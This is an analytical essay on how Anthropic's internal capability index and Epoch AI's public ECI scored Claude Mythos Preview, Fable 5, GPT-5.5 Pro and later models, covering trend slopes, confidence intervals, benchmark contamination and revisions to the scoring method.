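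The same figures allow a rough check of the highest slope ratio, 4.28. If the old line rises 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview ends up 5.8 points above it, the model is 8.1 points above the line's value on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A gain of 8.1 points in 61 days is a rate of 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old slope. The LessWrong essay's reading of the April chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, also gives 48 points a year. The published slope of 67.4 points a year would require a gain of 11.3 points over the same period. Anthropic may have fitted its lines slightly differently, or refitting may have changed the scores, but 4.28 looks like the top of the plausible range.

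### The scale moves

Part of the difference between the April cards comes from a mix-up between two models that Anthropic released under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the original should score 130, but *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, explains that Anthropic accidentally gave that score to the newer version. Anthropic corrected the mistake in the Opus 4.7 card. The consultant had to extract the scores from the charts because Anthropic hadn't published them as a table.

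After the correction, the slope for the period before Mythos Preview was 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7, so the size of the unit probably changed. Moving the 130 mark alone would have shifted every score by the same amount and left the slope unchanged. The unit would change if GPT-5 stayed at 150, as it does on Epoch's scale, while the 130 mark moved to an older and weaker model. A change in the data could also have contributed. The naming mistake doesn't affect the slope ratio, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same number.

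The next change came at the end of May, when Anthropic estimated Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for previous launches. On this smaller set, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant found that the plotted values for all the older models had shifted slightly, and inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set. The consultant therefore had to revise the time-horizon predictions based on the April values.

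The gap between the models was more consistent than their scores. The figures in the Opus 4.7 card imply that Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7, compared with 4.2 points on the 11 evaluations.

Anthropic has published more numbers since then. The table lists its estimates by card date, with 95% intervals where Anthropic gave them.

| Model | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
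|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | | | |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | | |
| Mythos 5 | | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
| Opus 5 | | | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

Comparing scores across cards can mislead because Anthropic refits the entire index for each card. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, 1.3 points ahead of Opus 5 at 160.7. Opus 5's July score was 162.1, so using it instead would make the two models look level. Anthropic correctly notes that the shifts are well within its error bars, but Mythos 5's shift of 1.8 points between July and September is nearly as large as the gain from one model to the next.

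Adding benchmarks hasn't narrowed the intervals, either. Anthropic had results from 67 benchmarks for Mythos 5 in June and 97 in September, but the interval grew from 8.1 points to 9.2. For Opus 5, the number of benchmarks rose from 40 to 64, and the interval grew from 9.3 points to 9.8. Perhaps few of the added benchmarks were hard enough to help, which was also the problem with Mythos Preview.

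The intervals are so wide that the order of the top models means little. Opus 5's estimate was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company called the model statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. In the same card, it judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity and at helping to develop novel biological weapons.

### A single step or a steeper slope

The later models can help test two explanations for the April jump. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new model should be further above the old trend line than the last, but if Anthropic had made a single leap, the new models should all be about the same distance above it.

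Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in the June fit, compared with the 2.3 points expected over the 63 days between them at the old slope of 13.6 points a year. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5, compared with 3.1 expected over 84 days. The two gains, each measured within a single fit, total 4.9 points in 147 days, or about 12 points a year.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion by comparing each model with the trend. In July it still called the evidence inconclusive because Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend line. By September it interpreted the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time shift that had raised the whole trend without making it steeper.

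The estimates fit that reading well, though the close fit may be partly chance. Over 147 days, a one-point error in the total gain changes the slope by 2.5 points a year, and the September interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above its estimate. A real slope of 20 points a year would have produced a gain of about 8 points, only 3 more than Anthropic measured. The data are strong evidence against a slope of 67 points a year, but much weaker evidence against a modest acceleration.

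The next release makes it seem less certain that the jump Anthropic described as a one-off really was one. In November 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported the release of the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 gained about 9 points on Epoch's public index, which is comparable to the earlier jump, although public and internal scores can diverge and Epoch's change of method may account for part of the gain.

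AI may also be contributing more to the pace than it did in April. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report on the same launch, METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the speed of the company's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. If this second-hand account is accurate, the estimated speedup has reached the factor of two that Anthropic had judged to be beyond Mythos Preview.

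## Outside estimates of Mythos Preview's public index score

Anthropic published values of its own index only for Claude models, so they couldn't be used to compare Mythos Preview with the best models from OpenAI or Google. That comparison needs a score on the public ECI, which Epoch hadn't published, so anyone who wanted the score had to estimate it.

The most thorough outside estimate is *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the blog Point Estimate. It estimates the score in three ways and compares each result with the trend among the leading models of all developers.

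| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's code, using the card's scores on Epoch's benchmarks | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same code with a changed set of benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The first method uses only benchmarks that Epoch includes in its index and Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The second replaces one of them, the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, with SWE-bench Pro, and adds a few others that Epoch leaves out. Despite the similar name, SWE-bench Pro comes from a different team and has entirely different problems, and the post describes it as the better test.

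The second estimate is a slightly unfair comparison because the other models keep their scores from Epoch's original set. It also depends heavily on the SWE-bench Pro result. Without that result, the estimate falls by 0.9 points to 160.6, almost the same as the first estimate.

The third method estimates Mythos Preview's public score from its score on Anthropic's index, using a straight line fitted by least squares to the models that have both scores. The range comes from Anthropic's error bars, which had to be measured on the chart.

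A month of progress at the usual pace equals just under 1.2 ECI points, so each range is five or six points wide. Anthropic published the card on 7 April. For that date, Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 puts the trend line at 159.5, with a 90% prediction interval from 156.6 to 164.1. All three estimates are above the line and well inside the interval.

### Three methods, much the same data

The three estimates differ by only 1.15 points, but this agreement is limited evidence of their accuracy because they are not fully independent. The first two use the same code and many of the same scores from the same model card. The third starts from Anthropic's index, which probably includes many of the same results for Mythos Preview.

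Averaging the three estimates therefore removes little of the error. If each is typically off by 2 points and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically off by 1.9 points. Anything that made Mythos Preview look better on Anthropic's tests than it really was, such as memorised answers, would raise all three estimates.

A fourth estimate came from the writer Ramez Naam, whose chart converts Anthropic's values to the public scale and puts Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the result as about 161. Todd at first compared this with Anthropic's index as if the two were separate measurements, until a reader pointed out in the comments that Naam's chart uses Anthropic's data. Naam's 161 therefore adds almost no evidence to the 161 in the table.

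Others had doubts about the conversion itself. Naam had used Claude Opus to do it, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the chart's value for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, although most of its other values match. An error in that value probably matters little. If the conversion was a straight line fitted to nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, a value for Claude 3 Opus that was 3 points too high would lower the estimate for Mythos Preview by about 0.9 points.

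Todd relays a second objection, that 161 is probably slightly too high because Naam's chart didn't fully correct for Anthropic's mix-up between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The objection doesn't apply to the least-squares conversion in *How good is Mythos?*, because a fitted line gives the same public score however Anthropic shifts or stretches its scale, as long as all the Anthropic values come from the same chart.

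### On trend for the industry, a jump for Anthropic

Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, which is about five months of progress. The outside estimates put it one or two months ahead. Most of the difference comes from comparing the model with two different trend lines, not from disagreement about how good the model is.

Epoch's public scores are enough to draw two trend lines, one for Anthropic's models and one for the leading models of all developers. Nine Claude models set a new company record between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A straight line through their scores rises by 14.0 points a year and reaches 155.4 on 7 April 2026. The line for all developers is higher on that day, at 159.5, because Anthropic's models had been trailing the frontier.

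| Estimate for Mythos Preview | Above Anthropic's own line | Above the line for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| 160.35 | 4.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 161 | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

On the public scale, Mythos Preview was also about five points better than Anthropic's earlier models suggested it would be. About four of those points closed the gap to the frontier, and the rest put the model slightly ahead. The estimate of 161 was bound to agree with Anthropic's figure because it comes from Anthropic's index. The estimate of 160.35 is more informative because it comes from the benchmarks that Epoch uses.

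*Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimised its models for its internal benchmarks and so inflated its own index. This could explain part of the jump in that index but not most of it, because the jump is nearly as large on public tests.

Todd explains the gap between the two indices differently, guessing that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, while maths drives the upper end of Epoch's. That would fit the usual profile of Claude models, although Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ones. The guess may well be right, but little of the gap remains once both lines are on the same scale.

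Which reading matters depends on the forecast. Mythos Preview was a fairly ordinary data point for forecasting the highest ECI at the end of the year, since Epoch AI's September table lists GPT-5.5 Pro, released only 16 days later, at 161.7. The jump matters a great deal for forecasting the next Claude model, because a line through Anthropic's earlier models would have missed Mythos Preview's score by about five points.

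Todd thinks one of the likelier explanations is that Anthropic was catching up, which it can't keep doing at the same rate. Another is that Anthropic increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as the earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't repeat an increase of that size every two months. He doesn't rule out a real acceleration, but a single model is poor evidence for one.

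The lead over the industry trend also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* dates the other models by when they became generally available, but dates Mythos Preview by when its model card was published, because only selected partners could use it. Each month of delay would shorten its lead by a month, so a release two months later would have put even the highest of the three estimates on the trend line. The post cites OpenAI's o3 as an earlier case of a developer announcing impressive results months before release.

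### How much developers' own scores flatter a model

The card-based estimates treat Anthropic's own test results as if Epoch or an independent leaderboard had produced them. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) uses 180 pairs of scores to estimate that developers over-report their results by 1.13 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.74.

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Developers know their own models well and may run them with better prompts, better tools or more computation, so the result doesn't mean that they cheat.

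A bias of about one percentage point has little effect on the ECI estimate when the score is 50%, but a larger effect when the score is around 95%. On the two benchmarks used as examples earlier, the bias at 50% would raise the estimate by 0.2 points for ARC-AGI and 0.6 for WeirdML. If the developer reported 95% when the true score was just below 94%, the estimate would rise by about 1 point for ARC-AGI and 2.7 for WeirdML. Mythos Preview's card has several scores in that region, including 94.5% on GPQA Diamond and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

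Donahue also reports a gap of about 6 to 11 points between indices built from developers' scores and those built from third parties' scores. He measures this gap on his own scale, which spreads models much further apart than Epoch's does. He puts GPT-5 at 162.2 and Opus 4.6 at 177.0, while Epoch puts them at 150.0 and 155.0. Across the 12 models since o1 that appear in both tables, one of his points corresponds to about 0.35 ECI points, so the gap is roughly 2 to 4 ECI points.

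That is similar to the 3-point difference that Ho and colleagues found between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't, although theirs could have been due to chance. Neither figure measures exaggeration alone, because two indices that use different benchmarks and models can differ even if developers report every score honestly.

If the full 2 to 4 points applied to Mythos Preview, the estimate of 160.35 would fall to between 156 and 158, somewhat below the industry trend. The conversion from Anthropic's index is less affected by this bias because the fitted line corrects for any inflation that Anthropic's testing adds equally to all Claude models' scores. It can't correct for inflation that affects only Mythos Preview.

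Donahue's index allows a similar check because it uses developers' scores for nearly every model. Mythos Preview scores 186.6 on it, which a straight line fitted to the same 12 models converts to an ECI of about 158.6, with a 90% interval from roughly 155 to 162. This is lower than the estimates in the table but compatible with them. The estimate is rather rough because Donahue had only ten benchmark scores for Mythos Preview and the line has to extend well beyond Opus 4.6, the highest of the 12 on his scale.

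### The SWE-bench results

The average bias could hide much larger errors in individual scores. The most suspicious score on the card is the one for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in 82 of those 138 (59.4%). For example, some tests reject correct solutions because they require a particular function name that the problem description never mentions.

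If a model can't fairly solve those 82 problems, it can't fairly score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 problems, so even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* argues that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that memorisation isn't the main reason for the improvement.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Some faulty problems can still be solved, and a better model may be better at guessing the function name the test expects. But the best scores had barely moved for almost a year, and then Mythos Preview scored ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend.

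Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro doesn't entirely remove the contamination problem. SWE-bench Pro draws its public problems from code that developers are less likely to train on because it has strict open-source licences, and OpenAI found less contamination in it. Yet when Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised each solution, the median was higher for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), according to the post's reading of Anthropic's chart. Either Mythos Preview had seen more of SWE-bench Pro than expected, or the judge is unreliable, in which case its estimates are also poor evidence that the model didn't memorise answers.

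The choice makes little difference to the ECI estimate, which is 160.35 with SWE-bench Verified and 160.6 with neither test. The two sets also differ in a few other benchmarks, so the comparison is imperfect, but the suspicious 93.9% doesn't seem to be inflating the estimate. A forecaster who distrusts both results can leave them out and still get an estimate about a point above the trend.

### What later scores suggest

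Epoch AI seems never to have given Mythos Preview a general score. Todd found none in May, and Epoch's table of 1 September has no row for the model. This is probably because access to the model is limited and Epoch runs many of its tests of frontier models itself.

The closest substitute for a public index score is a cybersecurity-only index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. *How good is Mythos?* had earlier pooled the cyber tests available in May and found a lead of only 0.75 months, with 2.6 months at the optimistic end.

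The difference arose partly because some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several early benchmarks were also close to their ceiling. The post had called CyberGym its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, but Epoch AI suspects this benchmark is essentially saturated. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between the two models.

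The general estimates could have the same weakness, because several of the card's scores are also near the maximum and would not show a large lead. The best check is Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. It scored 162.5 in Epoch's September table, with a wide interval.

Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, the trend adds 2.4 points over that time, and Mythos 5 also scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index. Subtracting 2.4 from Fable 5's score gives an estimate of 160.1 for Mythos Preview, very close to the first estimate in the table. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch's initial score for Fable 5 was 161, which would give 158.6 for Mythos Preview.

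Fable 5 is only a proxy, and its safeguards affect its scores. It refuses some test questions, which Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where testers allowed this substitution, and dropped significantly where they counted refusals as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% and scored 53% in tests by Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic had reported 56.8% for the older Mythos Preview. The set-ups may differ, but refusals could plausibly have lowered Fable 5's ECI below what the underlying model can do, in which case 160.1 is too low.

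Estimates based on the other Claude models are similar, assuming that one point on Anthropic's index equals about one point on Epoch's. In May, Anthropic scored Mythos Preview 4.2 points above Opus 4.7 and 2.8 above Opus 4.8. Adding those gaps to the two models' public scores gives 160.1 and 160.5. Starting from Opus 4.6 gives a higher estimate, about 163, but this uses the eight-point gap from the April chart, which still had the wrong anchor. All three estimates use Anthropic's index, so they aren't independent of the conversion in the table, but the public scores they start from didn't depend on Mythos Preview's card.

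The public scores of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 give a rougher estimate that needs no conversion. Anthropic still called Mythos Preview its most capable model when it released Opus 4.8, which scores 157.7. Mythos Preview's successor, Fable 5, scores 162.5. If Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.8 and no better than Fable 5, its ECI was between those two scores, which would put it between a month and a half behind the industry trend and two and a half months ahead. Errors in the two scores, or refusals by Fable 5, could widen this range somewhat, but a general five-month lead over the industry would require an ECI of about 165.4, well above Fable 5's score.

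## Claude Fable 5: a score from few tests

Claude Fable 5's public score is a useful check on the Mythos Preview estimates, but it was very uncertain at first. In June 2026 Epoch put the model at 161, with a reported 90% interval of 156 to 169. ProPakistani reported that this score ranked the model first of 198, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and gave Anthropic its first lead on the index in over a year.

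Further testing was then on hold because Anthropic had withdrawn the model. Some testers had decided not to test it even before that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that anyone using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

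The score was still 161 in late July, when the newsletter Smol AI compared it with the first score for Opus 5. By 1 September, Epoch AI estimated it at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval had shrunk from 13 points to 6.4. One commentator had expected the score to be about 163 once more results came in.

The revised score fell well inside the June interval. Intervals of 13 and 6.4 points correspond to typical errors of roughly 4 and 2 points. If the September score only added new results to the old ones, a typical revision would have been between 3 and 4 points, so this one was smaller than usual. Some of the change may not come from new Fable 5 results, since GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by a similar amount over the summer.

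### What it takes to halve an interval

By the square-root rule, halving an interval's width takes four times as many independent scores. Epoch's September table doesn't list how many benchmarks it used for each model, but the rule gives a rough estimate. If Fable 5 had the minimum of four scores in June, the September interval would correspond to about 16, and if it had six, to about 24. According to Epoch AI, the whole index drew on 41 benchmarks in June, including old ones far too easy for a frontier model, so 16 is plausible but 24 would be a lot.

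The rule fails if the errors are even slightly correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the squared error of an average of n scores is proportional to r + (1 − r)/n. If r exceeds 1/13, or about 0.08, no number of additional tests can halve the error of a four-test average.

The real correlation could easily be higher than that. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Most of this agreement reflects general capability, which the index is supposed to measure, so these figures can't be used as r in the formula. But the higher figure within categories suggests that two coding tests, for example, share something besides general capability.

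The published interval can still halve, because resampling doesn't detect an error that all the results share. If every test overstates Fable 5's score by two points, every resample of those tests does too. The true error may therefore shrink less than the interval.

The kind of test matters as much as the number. Epoch AI's current method estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic tests count for less. If σ is that noise for a model scoring 50%, a result with expected score p determines a model's capability with a typical error of

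error = 2σ / (slope × √(p × (1 − p)))

The information in a result is inversely proportional to its squared error. On the same benchmark, a score of 95% gives only 19% as much information as a score of 50%, so it would take about five scores of 95% to replace one of 50%.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch's own results for two maths tests. Fable 5 scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on the corrected version of tier 4, the hardest. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on tier 4. By the formula, Fable 5's tier 4 score is 42% as informative as a score of 50% would be, while GPT-5.5's is 75% as informative, so the test measures GPT-5.5's capability more precisely.

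A steep benchmark also loses its advantage as models improve. With noise of 5 percentage points, ARC-AGI is far more precise than the shallower WeirdML for a model from last year at ECI 145.4. At Fable 5's level of 162.5, the errors are nearly equal, at 2.9 points for ARC-AGI and 3.1 for WeirdML, because the expected score is 97% on ARC-AGI but only 80% on WeirdML.

### What a single result can do

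Based on WeirdML v2 alone, Fable 5's software score would reportedly have been 169, 6.5 points above its September general score. If the WeirdML curve used above also applies to v2, a software score of 169 corresponds to about 87% on the benchmark. A benchmark score three percentage points higher would imply a software score of 173, and one three points lower would imply 166.

To avoid this sort of noise, Epoch AI publishes a software score only for models with results on at least two software benchmarks. Its method of computing intervals also needs several results, because it draws results at random from the model's list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. With one result, every draw would be the same, so the interval would show only the uncertainty about the benchmark and would be much too narrow.

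With two results, half of the draws contain one result twice and omit the other. If WeirdML implied a score of 169 and the second test implied 159, the interval would run from about 159 to about 169.

An outlier affects a score less when the score is based on more results. Suppose a model has five equally informative results, one implying a score of 169 and the other four averaging 159. The outlier raises the model's score by 2 points, from 159 to 161. With twenty results, the other nineteen averaging 159, it would raise the score by only half a point.

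FrontierMath shows another way a single result can mislead. On the tier 4 curve in *A benchmark is a sensor*, Fable 5's 88% would imply an ECI of about 171, and GPT-5.5's 75% would imply 167. Both are between 8 and 9 points above the models' general scores in September.

Two unrelated models scored above the essay's curve by almost the same amount, which suggests a problem with the curve. It may describe tier 4 as it was before Epoch corrected it. It may also overestimate the test's difficulty, as Ho and colleagues suspect their own method does for new, hard benchmarks.

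### How large the error usually is

Epoch's September table has intervals for 58 models released in 2026. Their median half-width is about 2.2 points, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 points. Fable 5's interval narrowed over the summer, but its half-width is still 3.2 points. Only three models, all from the Chinese developer MiniMax, have wider intervals.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Half-width |
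|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 146.7–149.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 3.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 146.0 | 138.5–147.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 8.6 |

The half-widths in the last two rows can't be read as a plus-or-minus, because the intervals aren't centered on the scores. Qwen3-Max's interval extends from 3 points below its score to 14 above. At the top of that range, it would be better than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released more than five months later. MiniMax-M2.7's interval extends from 7.5 points below its score to 2 above.

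The likely cause is that Qwen3-Max has few results and they disagree. If most of them point to about 143 and one or two point much higher, resamples made up mostly of those one or two would produce the long upper tail. An interval this wide is a reason to check the individual benchmark scores before using the ECI.

### Why the best models have wider intervals

The seven models from 2026 that score above 158 have an average half-width of 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the twenty that score between 150 and 156. The best models have more of their results near the top of the benchmarks' curves, where a score is least informative.

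The flattening also makes intervals lopsided, because near the ceiling an upward error shifts the estimate more than a downward one. Fable 5's June interval extended 8 points above the estimate and 5 below, and in September the upper side is longer for all of the top seven models. The pattern reverses at the floor, where stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, an early open model from 2023, scores 54.3 with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8, so the lower side is longer.

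The width of a model's interval also depends on its distance from the anchors. The seven narrowest intervals among the 2026 models all belong to models within three points of GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150 and so has no uncertainty. These models aren't necessarily the best tested.

Suppose the data leave the distance between the two anchor models uncertain by 10%. Because Epoch fixes that distance at 20 points, the uncertainty appears in the scores of all the other models instead. A score of 151 would shift by only 0.1 points, but Fable 5's score, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5's, would shift by about 1.25.

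Top models share that part of the error, so it matters less when comparing them. If the errors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were independent, the September scores would give Fable 5 about a 60% chance of being the better model. Removing the shared part would raise that probability a little, but the June headline about first place would still rest on weak evidence. Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists direct comparison between models as one benefit of the newer Bayesian method.

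### What the interval leaves out

The interval assumes that each score is a fair, if noisy, measurement of the model. Fable 5's refusals violated that assumption. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and at 55.6% when it counted refusals as failures. Correcting for guessing changes these scores to 91% and 41%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the two corrected scores would imply capabilities almost 13 points apart, twice the width of Fable 5's September interval.

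One figure includes help from another model and the other measures the safeguards along with the capability, so neither is simply wrong. But the interval can't reflect a result that nobody entered. The Bayesian method's noise estimates cover the usual scatter on each benchmark, and a problem specific to one model would barely affect them.

Selective reporting is less of a concern for Fable 5's public score than for an estimate made from its model card, because Epoch relies little on developers' own results for frontier models. Ho and colleagues estimated a bias of 3 points. A similar bias in a forecast made only from the card would be about as large as the half-width of Fable 5's interval, and resampling the card's scores wouldn't reveal it.

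Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this can make the index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models such as Fable 5 over open-weight ones, even if every interval is statistically correct.

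Resampling can only draw on existing benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that people build benchmarks in response to the models they have, so the tests and the models aren't independent. The essay suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024, seen in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, could be an artefact common to both measures. This is hard to test, and it is a bigger problem for long trends than for comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 Pro.

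The interval only partly reflects a model's uneven strengths. If Epoch AI has both coding and maths results for a model, disagreement between them widens the interval. If it has only coding results, those results may agree with each other and all be off in the same direction. Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude were strong in software, so a first score based mainly on coding tests would tend to be too high.

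Marking down a new Claude model's early score may not correct for this, because the profile can change. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's tier 4, and a few months later Fable 5 scored 88%. Fable 5's general score also rose over the summer, so marking it down in June would have made the forecast worse.

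## GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra: scores revised after release

The public score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro also rose after release, as Fable 5's did. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record in April 2026 with a first ECI of 159, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Its score was 160 by June and 161.7 in Epoch AI's table of 1 September. A forecast of 161.7 made in April would have missed the first score by almost 3 points, twice the average miss of the Opus rule, but matched the September score exactly.

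| Model | First score | Later scores | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (April 2026) | 160 (June), 161.7 (1 September) | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 (July 2026) | 161.6 (1 September) | +2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 or 167 (September 2026) | reportedly 169 (November) | +2 or +3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (December 2025) | 153.1 (1 September 2026), 153 (November) | −1 |

Scores shown as whole numbers are rounded, so the changes could be off by half a point or more. GPT-6 Astra has two first scores because Epoch's September pages give different numbers.

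The upward revisions are large but not alarming. GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 5 both first scored 159, which is right at the bottom of their September intervals (159.0 to 164.9 and 158.9 to 164.7). If GPT-5.5 Pro's first interval was about 13 points wide, like Fable 5's, its revision of 2.7 points is unremarkable. Epoch AI first gave Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship from November 2025, an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which had narrowed to 151.3 to 155.1 by September. Narrowing of that size usually comes with a revision of about 1.7 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by only 0.9.

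The top models' scores all rose together, which is a bit suspicious. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each gained more than a point between June and September, while Fable 5's lead only went from one point to 0.8. This could be a coincidence, but a cause that affects all the leading models would explain it more easily than a separate cause for each.

### New results and new tests

New results for a model are the simplest reason for its score to change. If GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 came from six equally informative results, six more averaging 164.4 would raise it to 161.7. The other models' scores would barely change, so this kind of revision is fairly easy to recognise.

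A model's score can also change without any new results for that model, because the scores are fitted jointly, as Epoch AI notes. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June and, according to Epoch AI, on 59 by 21 September. Each added benchmark connects models that previously had few tests in common. New models can also change older scores, because a hard test's difficulty is much easier to estimate once a few of them score 40% or 60% on it. If the test proves harder than Epoch had thought, every model tested on it gets more credit for its result.

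Ho and colleagues suspected that the method overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks. If it does, later data should lower the leading models' scores. Those scores rose over the summer, so either this effect is small or something else outweighed it.

### Correcting FrontierMath

One possible explanation is the correction of FrontierMath. Epoch found errors in 43% of the original problems in tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in tier 4, so a perfect model could score only about 57% on tiers 1 to 3 and 60% on tier 4. Epoch now divides the old scores by these ceilings, and it uses the corrected second version, released in June 2026, for any model that has a result on it.

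In April, Tech Jacks Solutions gave GPT-5.5 Pro 52% on tiers 1 to 3 and 40% on tier 4, marking both scores as provisional. These are 91% and 67% of their respective ceilings, so the model scored close to the maximum on tiers 1 to 3.

The correction raises every model's score, so the estimated difficulty falls and cancels much of the gain, though not equally for all models. A weaker model that scored 20% on the original tier 4, for example, would score 33% after the correction. On a curve with a slope of 0.21, the original scores of 20% and 40% put GPT-5.5 Pro 4.7 ECI points ahead of the weaker model, while the corrected scores put it 6.6 points ahead. The gap widens because the flawed problems had imposed a ceiling that Epoch's formula didn't account for, which compressed the differences between models near the top.

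The effect on the overall ECI is smaller because FrontierMath is only part of the index, and a refitted slope could offset some of it. The correction matches the summer's rises in direction and timing, but up to 18 new benchmarks were also added around then, so the correction is a plausible but unproven cause of GPT-5.5 Pro's revision.

### The change to a Bayesian fit

Epoch changed its statistical method too late to explain the summer's score revisions, since the table of 1 September still used the old method. On 21 September, Epoch's list of benchmarks still used the old entry rule, which required four scores of any size, and included 264 models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* ranks only 242 models on 23 November, which suggests that the stricter rule was in force by then. The methodology page of 1 December describes the Bayesian fit in full. Epoch therefore seems to have switched between late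 September and late November.

The switch changes how much each result counts. If the old fit treated misses of the same size equally everywhere on the curve, as ordinary least squares does, a score of 95% had about 1/28 of the influence of a score of 50%. Under the noise model that Epoch AI now uses, it has about a fifth. Frontier models have the most scores near the ceiling, so the switch could affect them more than others. It could raise or lower their overall scores, depending on whether their near-perfect results are better or worse than expected from their other results.

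Switching from a single best fit to an average also raises a score slightly when the uncertainty extends further up than down. GPT-5.5 Pro's September interval extends 3.2 points up and 2.8 down, so this effect would probably add a few tenths of a point at most.

To see how far scores actually moved, one can compare the September table with Epoch's November pages for older models, including Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*.

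| Model | 1 September 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 | +2.0 |
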